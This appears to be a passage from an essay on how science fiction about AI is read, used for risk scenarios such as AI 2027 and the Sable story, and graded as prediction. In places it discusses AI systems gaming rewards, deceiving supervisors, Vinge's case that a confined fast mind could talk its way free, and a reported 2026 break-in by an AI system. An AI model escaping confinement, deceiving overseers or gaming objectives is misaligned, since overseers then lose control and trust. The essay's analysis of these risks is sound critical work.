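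Scholars can also find different meanings in one film. In Spielberg's *A.I.*, a couple whose son is gravely ill adopt David, a robot boy built to love, and abandon him after their son comes home. Kakoudaki argues that because the parents treat a real child and an artificial one as interchangeable, the real child was endangered too. Heffernan argues that the robots that crowds hunt and destroy for sport represent an underclass. She also thinks David represents the AI industry, because he believes that a fairy tale can come true. The film supports all three readings, so a critic who claims that the robot stands for the poor tells us little without naming details that the other readings leave unexplained. Le Guin resisted this kind of decoding altogether. She wrote that the future in fiction is a metaphor, but that she would not have written the novel if she could have said plainly what it was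 a metaphor for.

### *R.U.R.* as a play about labour

The case for reading *R.U.R.* as a play about labour is unusually strong, because the play includes economic detail that a story meant only to frighten would have little need for. In an early English version, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), placards on the office wall advertise Robots as the cheapest labour. When Domin asks Helena what sort of worker is best, she suggests the most honest and hard-working, and he tells her it is the cheapest. The business manager reports that the price of a Robot has fallen from $10,000 to $150 in fifteen years, that a Robot costs three-quarters of a cent an hour including food, and that factories without Robots will fail. The engineer adds that each Robot replaces two and a half workmen. Dr Gall, a scientist, is giving the Robots nerves that feel pain so that they will stop breaking their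 fingers in the machinery.

The human workers also have a story, though it happens offstage. The builder Alquist objects that every worker in the world will be unemployed. Domin agrees, but promises that within ten years goods will be practically free and nobody will be poor. Ten years later, Helena recalls that American workmen smashed the Robots, people gave the Robots guns to use against the workmen, and governments then turned the Robots into soldiers. Robots in the port of Le Havre form an organisation and issue a manifesto to all the Robots of the world, much as Marx and Engels addressed the workers. The Robots kill everyone else but spare Alquist because he is a worker.

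Other details fit the labour reading less well. Radius, a Robot with an improved brain, does not ask for wages or shorter hours. He tells Helena, "I want to be master over people." The leaders of the revolt come from a few hundred Robots whose formula Gall has secretly changed because Helena wanted them to be more human. Čapek seems to have meant the play to be about both labour and technology. When London critics concentrated on the Robots, he replied in a London magazine that he had been "much more interested in men than in Robots", according to Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. But John Jordan, in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’*, quotes him telling the same magazine that "the product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands". Jordan connects this with Čapek's horror at the mechanical and chemical weapons of the First World War.

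### Laws that had to go wrong

Asimov's three laws of robotics put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival last. Tassanyi observes that the laws make robots safe tools and also reinforce their subordinate position. Read as a metaphor, they resemble a code for servants. They also helped Asimov write stories, because each way he found for them to fail could give him a new puzzle.

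In "Runaround" (1942), two men on Mercury need selenium to repair the equipment that protects them from the sun, and they send a robot called Speedy to fetch it. When he doesn't come back, they find him running in circles round the selenium pool and talking nonsense. One of the men gave the order casually, so the second law pulls Speedy towards the pool only weakly. His makers strengthened the third law because he was expensive, and since there is danger near the pool, that law pushes him away harder the closer he gets. He is stuck circling at the distance where the push equals the pull. The men try increasing the danger, but this only makes him run in a wider circle. Finally one of them walks out into the deadly sunlight, and the first law, which outranks the other two, makes Speedy rescue him.

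"Little Lost Robot" (1947) depends on a clause in the first law that forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. Scientists work near radiation that is harmless to them for short periods, but it ruins the robots that keep rushing in to save them. The manufacturer therefore leaves the clause out of a few robots, which makes them more dangerous than the scientists realise. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to. One irritated scientist tells a modified robot to go and lose itself, and it obeys by hiding among 62 others that look the same.

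Will Slocombe, in *What science fiction tells us about our trouble with AI*, describes a later variation in the 2004 film *I, Robot*, where the computer VIKI finds another logical interpretation of laws designed to protect people and turns against humanity. Slocombe thinks such stories reveal far more about attitudes to AI than about the technology. This is certainly right about the laws in one respect, because Asimov needed them to fail whether or not real safety rules would. The number of failures in his stories is therefore no evidence of how often real rules fail.

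### Do AI leaders read fiction literally?

Heffernan also argues that warnings of extinction from AI come from fiction that scientists mistook for fact. Her argument covers the Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023, which the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed along with the prominent researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, wrote in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control in the way mentioned in *Erewhon*. But Butler wrote it as satire, and its machine-haters spend years arguing over whether a device for pressing laundry is dangerous. In a preface he called the novel's argument about machines a "specious misuse of analogy". Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, remarked in the 1960s that it was sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously.

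The references are real, but they show less than Heffernan claims. Before Turing mentioned Butler, he gave reasons for his conclusion, including that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He might well have cited a famous novel even if those reasons alone had convinced him. Good also argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. A critic might reply that each improvement could be harder than the last, but *Erewhon* doesn't help us decide whether it would be. In the case of *2001*, the film-maker got the predictions from Good and Minsky. Heffernan calls this a circle in which fiction and science inspire each other, but if so, fiction is not the only source of the ideas.

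Even if every warning had come from a novel, the warnings could still be true, just as a likeness to *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* did not refute Bostrom's paperclip example. Heffernan also makes the 2023 statement sound more like a film plot than it was. She summarises it as a warning that a superintelligent AI might evolve, outsmart humans and turn against them. The statement was a single sentence calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, and it did not say how extinction might happen. Some signatories could have been thinking of people who misuse AI.

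Heffernan's complaint that fiction often stands in for proof deserves a better answer, because nobody has observed an AI doing anything close to wiping out humanity. But she also quotes the center's list of dangers, which includes flawed objectives, deception and resistance to shutdown, and researchers can look for these in existing systems. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program they had trained to play a boat-racing game. The program earned points by hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets as they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players without ever finishing the race. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is more serious evidence of the same general kind. Neither case shows that extinction is likely, and a critic can argue that both fall far short of it, but that argument has to address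 the systems rather than where Turing got the idea.

Heffernan also thinks that fear of rogue machines is a psychological displacement, which lets people in the AI industry avoid facing the damage their industry does to society and the environment. This might be true of some of them. A researcher could test it by checking whether the people who worry most about extinction are less willing than their colleagues to admit this damage, but Heffernan reports no such comparison. She also argues that investors put billions into AI and neglected proven ways to reduce environmental damage, such as heat pumps and electric trains. That could be a mistake even if the fear of AI were entirely sincere.

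*Science Fiction Tried to Warn Us about AI. Or Did It?* (World Literature Today, 2023) suggests that technologists may have enjoyed the excitement of stories about AI and dismissed their warnings.

### What a metaphor can teach about machines

A story in which robots stand for workers can still contain something useful about real machines, as long as the useful part doesn't depend on the robots being like people. Radius wants to rule because Čapek gave him a human ambition, so we can't learn anything about software from him. Gall's account of why nobody closes the factory is more useful, because everyone in it would have the same reasons to continue if the Robots were unfeeling machines. He tells Helena that universities have petitioned for limits on production because they fear human extinction, but the shareholders refuse, governments want more Robots for their armies, and manufacturers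 keep ordering. He says anyone who demanded a complete stop would be stoned to death, since it is so convenient to have Robots do the work. The play can lead readers to ask whether real companies and governments would act this way, but answering that requires evidence about those companies and governments.

Hermann reads AI in fiction as a symbol of unaccountable power, but real AI can also be part of an unaccountable bureaucracy. If an office uses software to refuse somebody's benefits and no official can explain the decision, the applicant is in much the same position as Kafka's clerk. Kafka's observations about people who cannot learn the case against them then apply directly.

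Asimov's lost robot and the racing boat program fail in the same way, although the robot understands English and the program understood nothing. The scientist who said "lose yourself" wanted to be left alone, and the researchers who rewarded points wanted the boat to win. Each instruction was only a substitute for what somebody wanted, and carrying it out fully defeated the purpose. Someone who remembers Asimov's story might check what else would earn points before switching the program on.

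## How fiction is used to generate risk scenarios

Stories can help people think of dangers, although Tversky and Kahneman warned that they are a poor tool for judging how likely those dangers are. A planner who lists forty dangers and finds that thirty-five are implausible has lost only an afternoon, so it makes sense to welcome strange ideas from fiction writers.

Experiments on imagination give some support to separating the task of generating risk scenarios from that of estimating their likelihood. In *Back to the Future*, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) found that people explained events at greater length, and with more specific incidents, when the outcome was presented as certain. Similarly, a novelist who has decided that a computer escapes from a laboratory has to find a way out for it, and she may find one that the laboratory has overlooked. But imagining an outcome can also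 make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. In results published in 1978, each group thought its imagined winner more likely to win, though neither had learned anything new about the election. Somebody who has spent a month writing about a machine revolt is therefore a poor choice to estimate the chance of one.

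### Good, Vinge and the Three Laws

Good's remark about taking science fiction seriously, which Heffernan holds against him, comes from his 1965 essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, and he found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction made this point. Novelists had already asked what happens if the machine is not docile, and Good gave engineers a reason to ask too. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his argument about machines designing better machines does not depend on it.

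The novelist Vernor Vinge took up Good's idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a 1993 symposium sponsored by NASA. He expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based part of his case on the experience of fiction writers, saying that those who tried to extrapolate carefully increasingly met "an opaque wall across the future" because they could not describe characters much cleverer than themselves. This is weak evidence that such minds are coming, because novelists would struggle to write a superintelligence whether or not anyone ever built one.

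Vinge tells a more useful story in his paper. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with limited contact with masters who think a million times more slowly. He argues that over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. The underlying claim is that people cannot safely confine a much faster mind if they mean to act on what it tells them. Researchers can test a small version of this claim by having a weak system monitor a stronger one and counting what the weaker one fails to catch.

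Policy drafters also took up Asimov's laws, but mostly found fault with them. When South Korea announced a robot ethics charter in 2007, press reports said that the drafters would draw on the laws and that a science fiction writer was among them. In 2010, a group convened by two British research councils wrote five principles of robotics that deliberately departed from Asimov by making humans responsible, rather than placing duties on the robot. In February 2017, the European Parliament passed a resolution that kept the laws but applied them to the designers, producers and operators of robots, since the laws cannot be converted into machine code. The laws were most useful to the British and European drafters as something to correct, because they led to the question of who is responsible when a robot does harm, which matters more to legislators than it did to Asimov's plots.

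To see how often researchers refer to science fiction, Jordan, Mubin and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature*, searched 5,812 papers from CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers, for "science fiction" and its variant spellings. Only 83 papers, or 1.4%, contained a match, and in 31 of those the mention was trivial, as when someone in a study of internet searching wanted science fiction books for children. Of the other 52, ten concerned robots and AI. Some of these only observed that robots from fiction were becoming real, and one used a line of HAL's in its title. The clearest influence was outside robotics and AI, where the inventors of a way to fold the space in a large on-screen image credited Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, whose starships travel by folding space.

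These counts can overstate or understate fiction's influence. A researcher who quotes HAL may have taken only a title from *2001*, while another may choose not to mention the film that gave her the whole idea. Jordan and colleagues suspect that explicit references reflect only a fraction of the influence, and proposed interviews to check. They also found that 37 of the 52 papers dated from 2010 or later, but did not adjust for changes in the size of the conference. Jordan (2018), in *Investigating the Intersection of Science Fiction, Human-Computer Interaction and Computer Science Research*, described a larger collection of 1,400 papers that he had yet to analyse. Neither project examined whether a story had helped anyone notice a risk.

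### Organisations that commission stories

Brian David Johnson, then the futurist at Intel, turned story-writing into a design exercise he called science-fiction prototyping. His 2011 book sets out five steps. The writer picks a technology and builds a world around it, introduces the moment when the technology changes something, follows the effects on people, shows how people adapt or fix the problem, and asks what the story has taught.

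Suppose a team is designing software that orders medicines for hospitals. Its story might be set in a small hospital on a winter night, when the software decides to swap a scarce drug for a cheaper one. The nurses discover that nobody on the shift remembers how to order by hand, and a retired pharmacist talks them through it by phone. The team might then decide that staff should practise ordering by hand twice a year. The story doesn't show how often the swap would happen, but it gives the team something to check before the software goes on sale.

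The French armed forces ministry used professional authors for a similar purpose. In 2019 its Defence Innovation Agency announced the Red Team, named after the military term for people who play the enemy. PSL, a Paris university, ran the programme, in which about ten writers and artists imagined conflicts between 2030 and 2060. Scientists advised on whether the technology was plausible, and officers worked out what the army would have to do. In one published scenario, people live in personalised versions of reality, so soldiers who come to evacuate a city meet residents who do not see the danger. An officer who had planned only for blocked roads might learn from this scenario. The ministry kept other scenarios secret.

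In 2023 the British defence ministry's laboratory, Dstl, published *Stories from Tomorrow*, a collection it had commissioned from the American writers P. W. Singer and August Cole. Their method, which they call useful fiction, adds characters and a plot to existing research so that busy officials will read to the end. The method mainly spreads knowledge that specialists already have, so it could work very well without identifying any danger new to the laboratory.

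The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology, has used storytellers both to warn about risks and to explore them. Its 2017 film *Slaughterbots* shows palm-sized drones that recognise faces and kill people. The weapons analyst Paul Scharre objected that defenders could find ways to stop such drones and that governments were unlikely to mass-produce them for killing civilians. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, who appears in the film, published a reply with several colleagues. Their debate about costs, defences and motives was more useful than one about whether the film would come true.

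In 2022 the institute ran a worldbuilding contest with prizes of up to $100,000. Contestants had to describe a hopeful 2045 in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, had existed for at least five years without a catastrophe. They wrote short stories about daily life in that world and a year-by-year timeline of how it came about. The timeline is the most useful part for finding problems. For example, a contestant who writes "nations agree to inspect one another's data centres" under 2031 has to put something under 2030 that would make them agree. But because the organisers required a hopeful ending, the number of hopeful entries is not evidence of how likely such a future is.

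None of these programmes appears to have published a test of whether it improved anyone's foresight, though such a test would not be difficult to design. Two groups of planners could receive the same briefing, with one writing stories and the other listing risks in the usual way. Reviewers who did not know which group had produced which work could then count the plausible dangers in each that specialists had missed, and check some years later which had appeared. Many organisations rely on expert review instead. The think tank CFG, for example, convened independent experts and used their structured feedback to refine drafts of the AI scenarios it published. Such review can remove mistakes, but experts who approve a scenario in advance may share its writers' blind spots.

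### *AI 2027*, a story with dates

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a forecast in the form of a story. The project calls it a scenario but gives predictive accuracy as the goal, so it can turn out wrong more easily than the scenarios above, which were not presented as predictions. The story follows an invented company, OpenBrain, which builds AI systems that speed up its own research until, during 2027, the systems surpass all humans at all tasks. In one ending, the companies race on and the machines take over. In the other, the companies slow down and things go better.

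A team led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time. They drafted the events up to mid-2025, continued to the end, then threw the draft away and started again. They held about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies, and more than 100 people commented on a draft. Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun, in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025), that five people had worked on it full-time for more than half a year. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging but, according to Kokotajlo, did not change the events. Settling the events before polishing the prose gives some protection against good-story bias.

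Kokotajlo gave Sun an example of a possibility that the team found this way. In one of the games, a player suggested using very capable AI to build lie detectors that worked. The team had never considered this but thought it was probably feasible. The lie detectors made a treaty between the United States and China easier to enforce, because each side could regularly question the other's leaders. They also let a president test his own officials for loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. A government could now ask what it would do if reliable lie detectors arrived, even if the rest of the story were worthless, though the game doesn't show that they will arrive.

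Kokotajlo also separates finding a possible scenario from judging how likely it is. He told Sun that the probability of "literally this scenario happening is extremely small", because each added claim lowers it. When the team published, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. Inference Magazine's review, *AI 2027*, recommends reading the scenario both as a forecast and as speculative fiction that grew out of the culture of the AI laboratories.

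*AI 2027* contains dates and figures, so people can check its predictions. The AI Futures Project graded them itself in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) and again in August. The table gives some of the results. SWE-bench Verified is a test in which AI systems fix real software faults.

| *AI 2027* | What the project found |
|---|---|
| The best score on SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
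| The leading company earns revenue at a rate of $18 billion a year by late 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The first $500 billion valuation comes in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it by October 2025 |
| The leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | The lead was about two months at most |
| China's government begins merging the country's AI research in mid-2026 | The project saw no sign of this |
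| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | The gap was about seven months |

For the quantitative claims, the project estimated how fast the world was moving compared with the story. A pace of 100% would mean events were on schedule, and 50% would mean they were taking twice as long. In February the project estimated the overall pace at roughly 65% and judged most of the descriptive claims to be on schedule. In August it estimated the pace at 70–90%.

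The February figure depends heavily on how the project combines the results. The project averaged categories of prediction, whereas averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. It used categories because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. That is a fair reason, but someone else could reasonably have chosen a method that gave a higher figure. The result for one measure varied even more, depending on which forecast curve was used for comparison. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Progress on this measure was at 104% of the pace of one curve from the project's forecasting model, but 66% of the pace of the curve the project originally published, which contained an error.

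The rise between February and August does not show that AI sped up, because the project had changed its method. It had dropped old predictions from the count, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores such as the disappointing SWE-bench result, and had changed how it estimated AI's effect on research. In August it said its biggest error was on public attention to AI, and wondered whether it had chosen the wrong survey to measure this. It may well have, but people grading their own predictions are more likely to think of such excuses when they were wrong than when they were right, so an independent grader would be better.

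A grade also needs a comparison, such as forecasts made without a story. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written jointly with the AI Futures Project, analyses a survey that covered some of the same measures as *AI 2027*. Respondents expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the result was 81%. They also expected the leading AI companies' combined revenue to be about half the actual figure. The survey questions do not exactly match the forecasts in *AI 2027*. Still, both sets of forecasts were too high on SWE-bench, and the story's revenue forecast was more accurate. This is too little evidence to show that writing a story makes forecasters more accurate.

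It would be hard to show even with more data, because most of the numbers did not come from the story. The project says it based its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 largely on extending past trends in a straight line, so a good grade for those years is mainly evidence for that method. The story contributed more to the claims about how companies and governments would behave, and the results there are mixed. The Chinese government did not do what the mid-2026 chapter describes. The story also has one company clearly in the lead, whereas several are actually close together. That error may be partly due to the convenience of following a single company.

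Nobody can yet grade the chapters of *AI 2027* that matter most for AI risk, in which AI systems acquire aims of their own and deceive the people who supervise them. *AI 2027* correctly predicted that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable in 2025, but this should hardly persuade a reader who doubts the later chapters, because she would probably have expected the same. The project uses its grades to adjust the scenario's dates. At 75% of the story's pace, AI that could replace a company's human programmers would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. This adjustment assumes that the later events will happen in the order written and that only the speed is wrong.

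In August the project also redefined the dates in its newer forecasts to assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This makes the forecasts easier to interpret for somebody deciding whether to slow down. It also makes them harder to prove wrong, because a missed date no longer counts clearly against a forecast if a government or company deliberately slowed down.

### The story of Sable

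Yudkowsky, who warned against generalising from fictional evidence, has also published a story. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superhuman AI made with current methods would kill everyone. The second of its three parts is a scenario set in the near future in which, according to SuperSummary, a company called Galvanic finishes training a model called Sable. Sable reasons in raw numbers, which its makers cannot read the way they could read sentences. It pursues plans they did not intend, and the events that follow include a global pandemic.

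Unlike *AI 2027*, the story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has no timetable to check against events. In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the story "isn't a prediction" and that the future could go many other ways. They wrote it because stories can be compelling in ways that dry reasoning cannot, and because they see value in imagining the future concretely. A later page, *Why did you pick this setup?*, says that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book. Sable, the story's AI, could take many routes, and the story follows one chosen arbitrarily.

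This is consistent with Yudkowsky's old complaint, provided readers keep to it. The story's details seem replaceable. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the video channel's retelling, which runs about 40 minutes, dropped several plot points and made Sable more like current models. These changes lost nothing important if the argument is sound.

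Critics think the book relies more heavily on its stories than that. *unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that the book offers vague theory illustrated by parables where a reader would expect evidence, and that nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself a story. The complaint is fair about the balance of the book, but it does not settle whether the theory is wrong. That depends on two claims that Yudkowsky and Soares make without relying on the Sable story: that such a system would be very hard to align and that people could not contain it.

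The book invites unconvinced readers to write their own detailed story of how everything goes. In its writers' experience, the optimistic stories rely on an AI that is unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. This is a good exercise for the same reason as the timeline in the worldbuilding contest, but it is a circular test, since only somebody who already accepts the book's arguments will agree about which stories are unrealistic. Showing that many routes lead to the same ending would require stories from people who disagree at the start, judged by a referee from neither side.

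### Putting fictional dilemmas to a real model

Researchers can collect dilemmas from existing stories instead of writing new ones. Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) did this on a large scale in *SciFi-Benchmark*. They asked Gemini, Google's language model, to list works in which a robot or an AI makes an ethical or unethical decision. The list had 824 titles, including films, television series, novels and 95 scientific books. For each title, the model recalled the moments of decision, described the situation in general terms, and gave the choice made in the story along with better and worse alternatives. The result was 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers.

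The model worked from memory, without the texts, and sometimes got a plot wrong. In its version of *The Terminator*, Skynet plans a nuclear attack to preserve life on the planet, but in the film it attacks because it sees people as a threat to itself. Sermanet and colleagues reply that a dilemma can be useful without matching the script. This is reasonable if the aim is to generate possibilities, but the collection reflects Gemini's recall of the stories and is a poor record of their actual content.

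The scores come from a much smaller set of 51 questions, drawn from *2001*, *R.U.R.*, "Runaround", *The Terminator*, *WALL-E* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which is not fiction. In one question, a spacecraft's computer has killed one astronaut, and another astronaut asks to come back inside. The possible answers include opening the airlock and explaining everything, refusing and falling silent, and inventing a malfunction. Three people labeled each answer as desirable or undesirable, and the main results use the 189 answers on which they all agreed. Gemini then labeled the same answers, and its score was the share of its labels that matched theirs.

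Without further guidance, Gemini matched them on 79.4% of the answers. Guessing would give about half. The team also gave it written rules, called a constitution, and asked whether each answer broke them. The highest score, 95.8%, came from Asimov's Three Laws after Gemini revised them once to remove ethical problems. The original laws scored 91.0%. Sermanet and colleagues point out that the comparison favours the rules, because it is easier to judge whether an answer breaks a rule than whether it is desirable.

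The paper contrasts these results with the decisions that machines make in the stories, only 21.2% of which matched what people wanted. The contrast is less impressive than it sounds because Gemini's score covers its verdicts on every listed answer, good and bad, while the fictional machines' score covers only what they did. Writers also choose moments when a machine does something alarming, so a low figure for the stories is unsurprising.

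The scores fell sharply when the team told Gemini to swap good and bad. Its answers then matched people's only 23.3% of the time without rules and 45.0% with the revised Three Laws. With a set of 128 rules derived from fiction, they matched 92.3% of the time, but the set and its amendments were as long as a short novel. One raw rule, derived from *R.U.R.*, barred a robot from starting violence against humans "unless in immediate self-defense". Gemini identified the loophole and closed it. The example shows how material from war stories can carry over the assumptions of war.

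Even a perfect score would not show that a model is safe to put in charge of anything. The model judged prewritten answers and took no action. Recognising that HAL ought to open the door requires knowledge of what people approve of, and a system, like a person, can have that knowledge without acting on it. The questions also make it obvious that there is a moral choice, whereas the OpenAI system that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had no list of options that included a decent one. And because Gemini wrote the questions from memory of the stories, a good score may partly reflect familiarity with how people talk about those stories, a limitation the team acknowledges.

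Sermanet and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Bostrom's paperclip disaster is unlikely. They used Gemini again to tag the reasons for bad decisions in 783 works, and the most common was misinterpreting an instruction, at 14.8%. Gemini rarely made such mistakes on the test, and it refused to turn people into paperclips. They infer that an AI clever enough to take over the economy would also have the common sense to understand what its makers meant. They may be right about that, but Bostrom claimed that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and a machine that understood its makers perfectly could still have a goal they did not share. Asking a model which answer is desirable does not reveal its goals.

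Their best evidence that the rules are useful outside fiction comes from the ASIMOV Benchmark, another set of questions, which a related project built mostly from images of real settings and hospital injury reports. Rules derived from science fiction were also among the top performers on this benchmark. This suggests that science fiction can supply sensible instructions for a robot in a kitchen or a hospital ward, although here too the model only judged descriptions of what a robot might do.

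## How past predictions and plots compare with what happened

A list of successful predictions cannot establish a track record for science fiction, even if every example is perfect, because it leaves out everything else the genre's writers imagined. People who treat science fiction as a forecast usually point to its successes. The Marginalian's *Why Science-Fiction Writers Are So Good at Predicting the Future* (2014) claims a "formidable track record" for the genre, citing Arthur C. Clarke on the iPad, Isaac Asimov on online education, Douglas Adams on ebooks, Ray Bradbury on reaching Mars and Jules Verne on the submarine. Some of these examples are weaker than they look. Humans land on Mars in 1999 in Bradbury's *The Martian Chronicles*, but only machines have landed there. Verne's submarine, the *Nautilus*, shares its name with a real one that Robert Fulton launched in 1800.

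### What a fair test needs

Suppose writers have published 5,000 science fiction stories, each containing four inventions or events that nobody had yet seen, for a total of 20,000. If the writers had no foresight, and each imagined thing had a one in a thousand chance of resembling something that later happened, we should still expect about 20 striking hits. If the writers did three times better than chance, we should expect about 60. Somebody could write a magazine article about five hits just as easily in either case, so the article is almost no evidence for or against foresight. The share of hits, 0.1% or 0.3%, would distinguish the two cases, but nobody can calculate it without counting the misses.

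In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022), the software engineer Dan Luu accuses professional futurists of exploiting how rarely people look up failed predictions. Somebody who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% of them right can advertise the 20 successes and leave out the other 480.

A fair test therefore starts with a list of authors or stories chosen by a rule unrelated to their accuracy and fixed before anyone checks the outcomes. The list includes everything that fits the rule, even the failed predictions. Lists of prophetic stories tend to leave out Asimov's "Everest", in which he predicted that no climber would conquer the mountain. Asimov liked to tell how the story came out seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the top, according to the British magazine Big Issue.

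The grader also needs a rule for vague cases. If a story from 1955 gives its hero a "pocket secretary", a generous grader will call it a smartphone, while a strict one will ask whether it makes calls or shows pictures. Either rule is fair if the grader writes it down first and applies it to every story. The rule should also cover dates, since a machine predicted for 1990 may appear in 2020.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein as forecasters

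The closest thing to a fair test of science fiction writers' predictions began with Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems ... fine*, explains that he wanted people who had thought about future technology but were not famous for having been right. He remembered that science fiction had a "Big Three", looked up who they were, and asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the predictions of Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The choice may still slightly favour good predictors, because writers whose futures soon looked silly were less likely to become classics.

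For *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech 2022), Arb gathered 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and searched them for predictions about technology. Graders gave each prediction two points if it was unambiguously right, one if ambiguous or a near miss, and none if unambiguously wrong. They also rated its difficulty from one, for something people already knew, to five, for something no existing trend suggested. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions.

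The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky's percentages exclude ambiguous cases and near misses, and the last column counts them all as wrong.

| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the ambiguous cases | Hit rate if they count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
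| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Of the harder predictions, rated four or five for difficulty, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, Clarke got 14 right and 10 wrong, and Heinlein got one right and 16 wrong. Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein predicted in one place that the common cold would be conquered and in another that people would still be looking for a cure, so one of the two predictions had to be right.

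These figures don't directly measure how well stories predict, because Arb didn't use fiction as a source, and novels might well do worse than the essays. Arb's spreadsheet does include Clarke's 1986 book about life in 2019, which contains imagined scenes. One of the book's failed predictions is that a character called Halley Archer begins "antideath hormone therapy" in 2002. Clarke may have expected such a treatment, or may only have wanted to liven up the chapter. Anyone grading novels would face that question throughout.

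The 1986 book also has predictions about AI. Arb marked two of them wrong: that computers would program computers, forcing thousands of programmers to retrain, and that robots would work as "cybernetic companions". It gave a near miss to the prediction that AI would be approaching the beginnings of human-level ability in 2019. AI systems now write a great deal of software, but this doesn't justify changing the first mark, because the target year was 2019 and a grader who extended the deadline for Clarke would have to do the same for other forecasters.

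Reasonable graders often disagree about the same prediction. Big Issue credits Clarke with foresight for saying in 1964 that surgeons in Edinburgh might one day operate on patients far away. Arb marked a similar prediction from 1960 wrong, commenting that remote surgery is "rare and dodgy". The verdicts differ partly because of the wording, since Clarke said in 1960 that every hospital would be able to call on the best specialists. Wright's *Robert Heinlein's Famous Predictions* reviews predictions that the critic Justin Rye had found laughably inaccurate, and judges them on the whole "both bold and accurate".

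Using a language model does not remove the problem. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had models find and score the predictions in one of Asimov's articles. The model's scores agreed with Arb's on seven of the ten predictions that both had found, but Spicer had adjusted his instructions to bring the scores closer to Arb's, which makes the agreement less reassuring. One model found between 6 and 17 predictions in the same article on different runs, so even the number of predictions in a text depends on who or what is reading it.

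### Why Karnofsky and Luu disagree

Karnofsky finds Asimov's predictions quite impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad, and concludes that the record gives no reason to give up on long-range forecasting. The three writers were making casual guesses, with little reasoning and no probabilities. He argues that forecasts of very powerful AI should do at least as well, because they use surveys of researchers and reports that took thousands of hours. Even a hit rate like Asimov's, in his view, would be enough reason to take them seriously.

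Luu's study found much lower accuracy. He graded the predictions of people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, taking each prediction as written. Of those whose predictions were definite enough to score, the best, Patrick Dixon, got 10% right. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Luu also graded some people outside the list, whom he chose because he remembered them as good predictors, and gave the programmer Steve Yegge about 50%. He thinks they did better because they knew their subjects in detail. This is plausible, but he can't prove it with people chosen this way.

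Part of the disagreement is that Luu counts near misses as wrong, but this cannot explain most of the gap. Across all three science fiction writers, the hit rate is 44% without the ambiguous cases and falls only to 37% if they all count as wrong. Luu's stronger objection is to what Arb accepted as a prediction. For example, Arb marked as right a statement that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well" come into full use, which could hardly turn out false. Luu would exclude such statements and mark several of Arb's other hits wrong. Even so, he accepts that the three writers did significantly better than his futurists when near misses in Arb's figures are counted as wrong, so the two studies differ partly because they graded different people.

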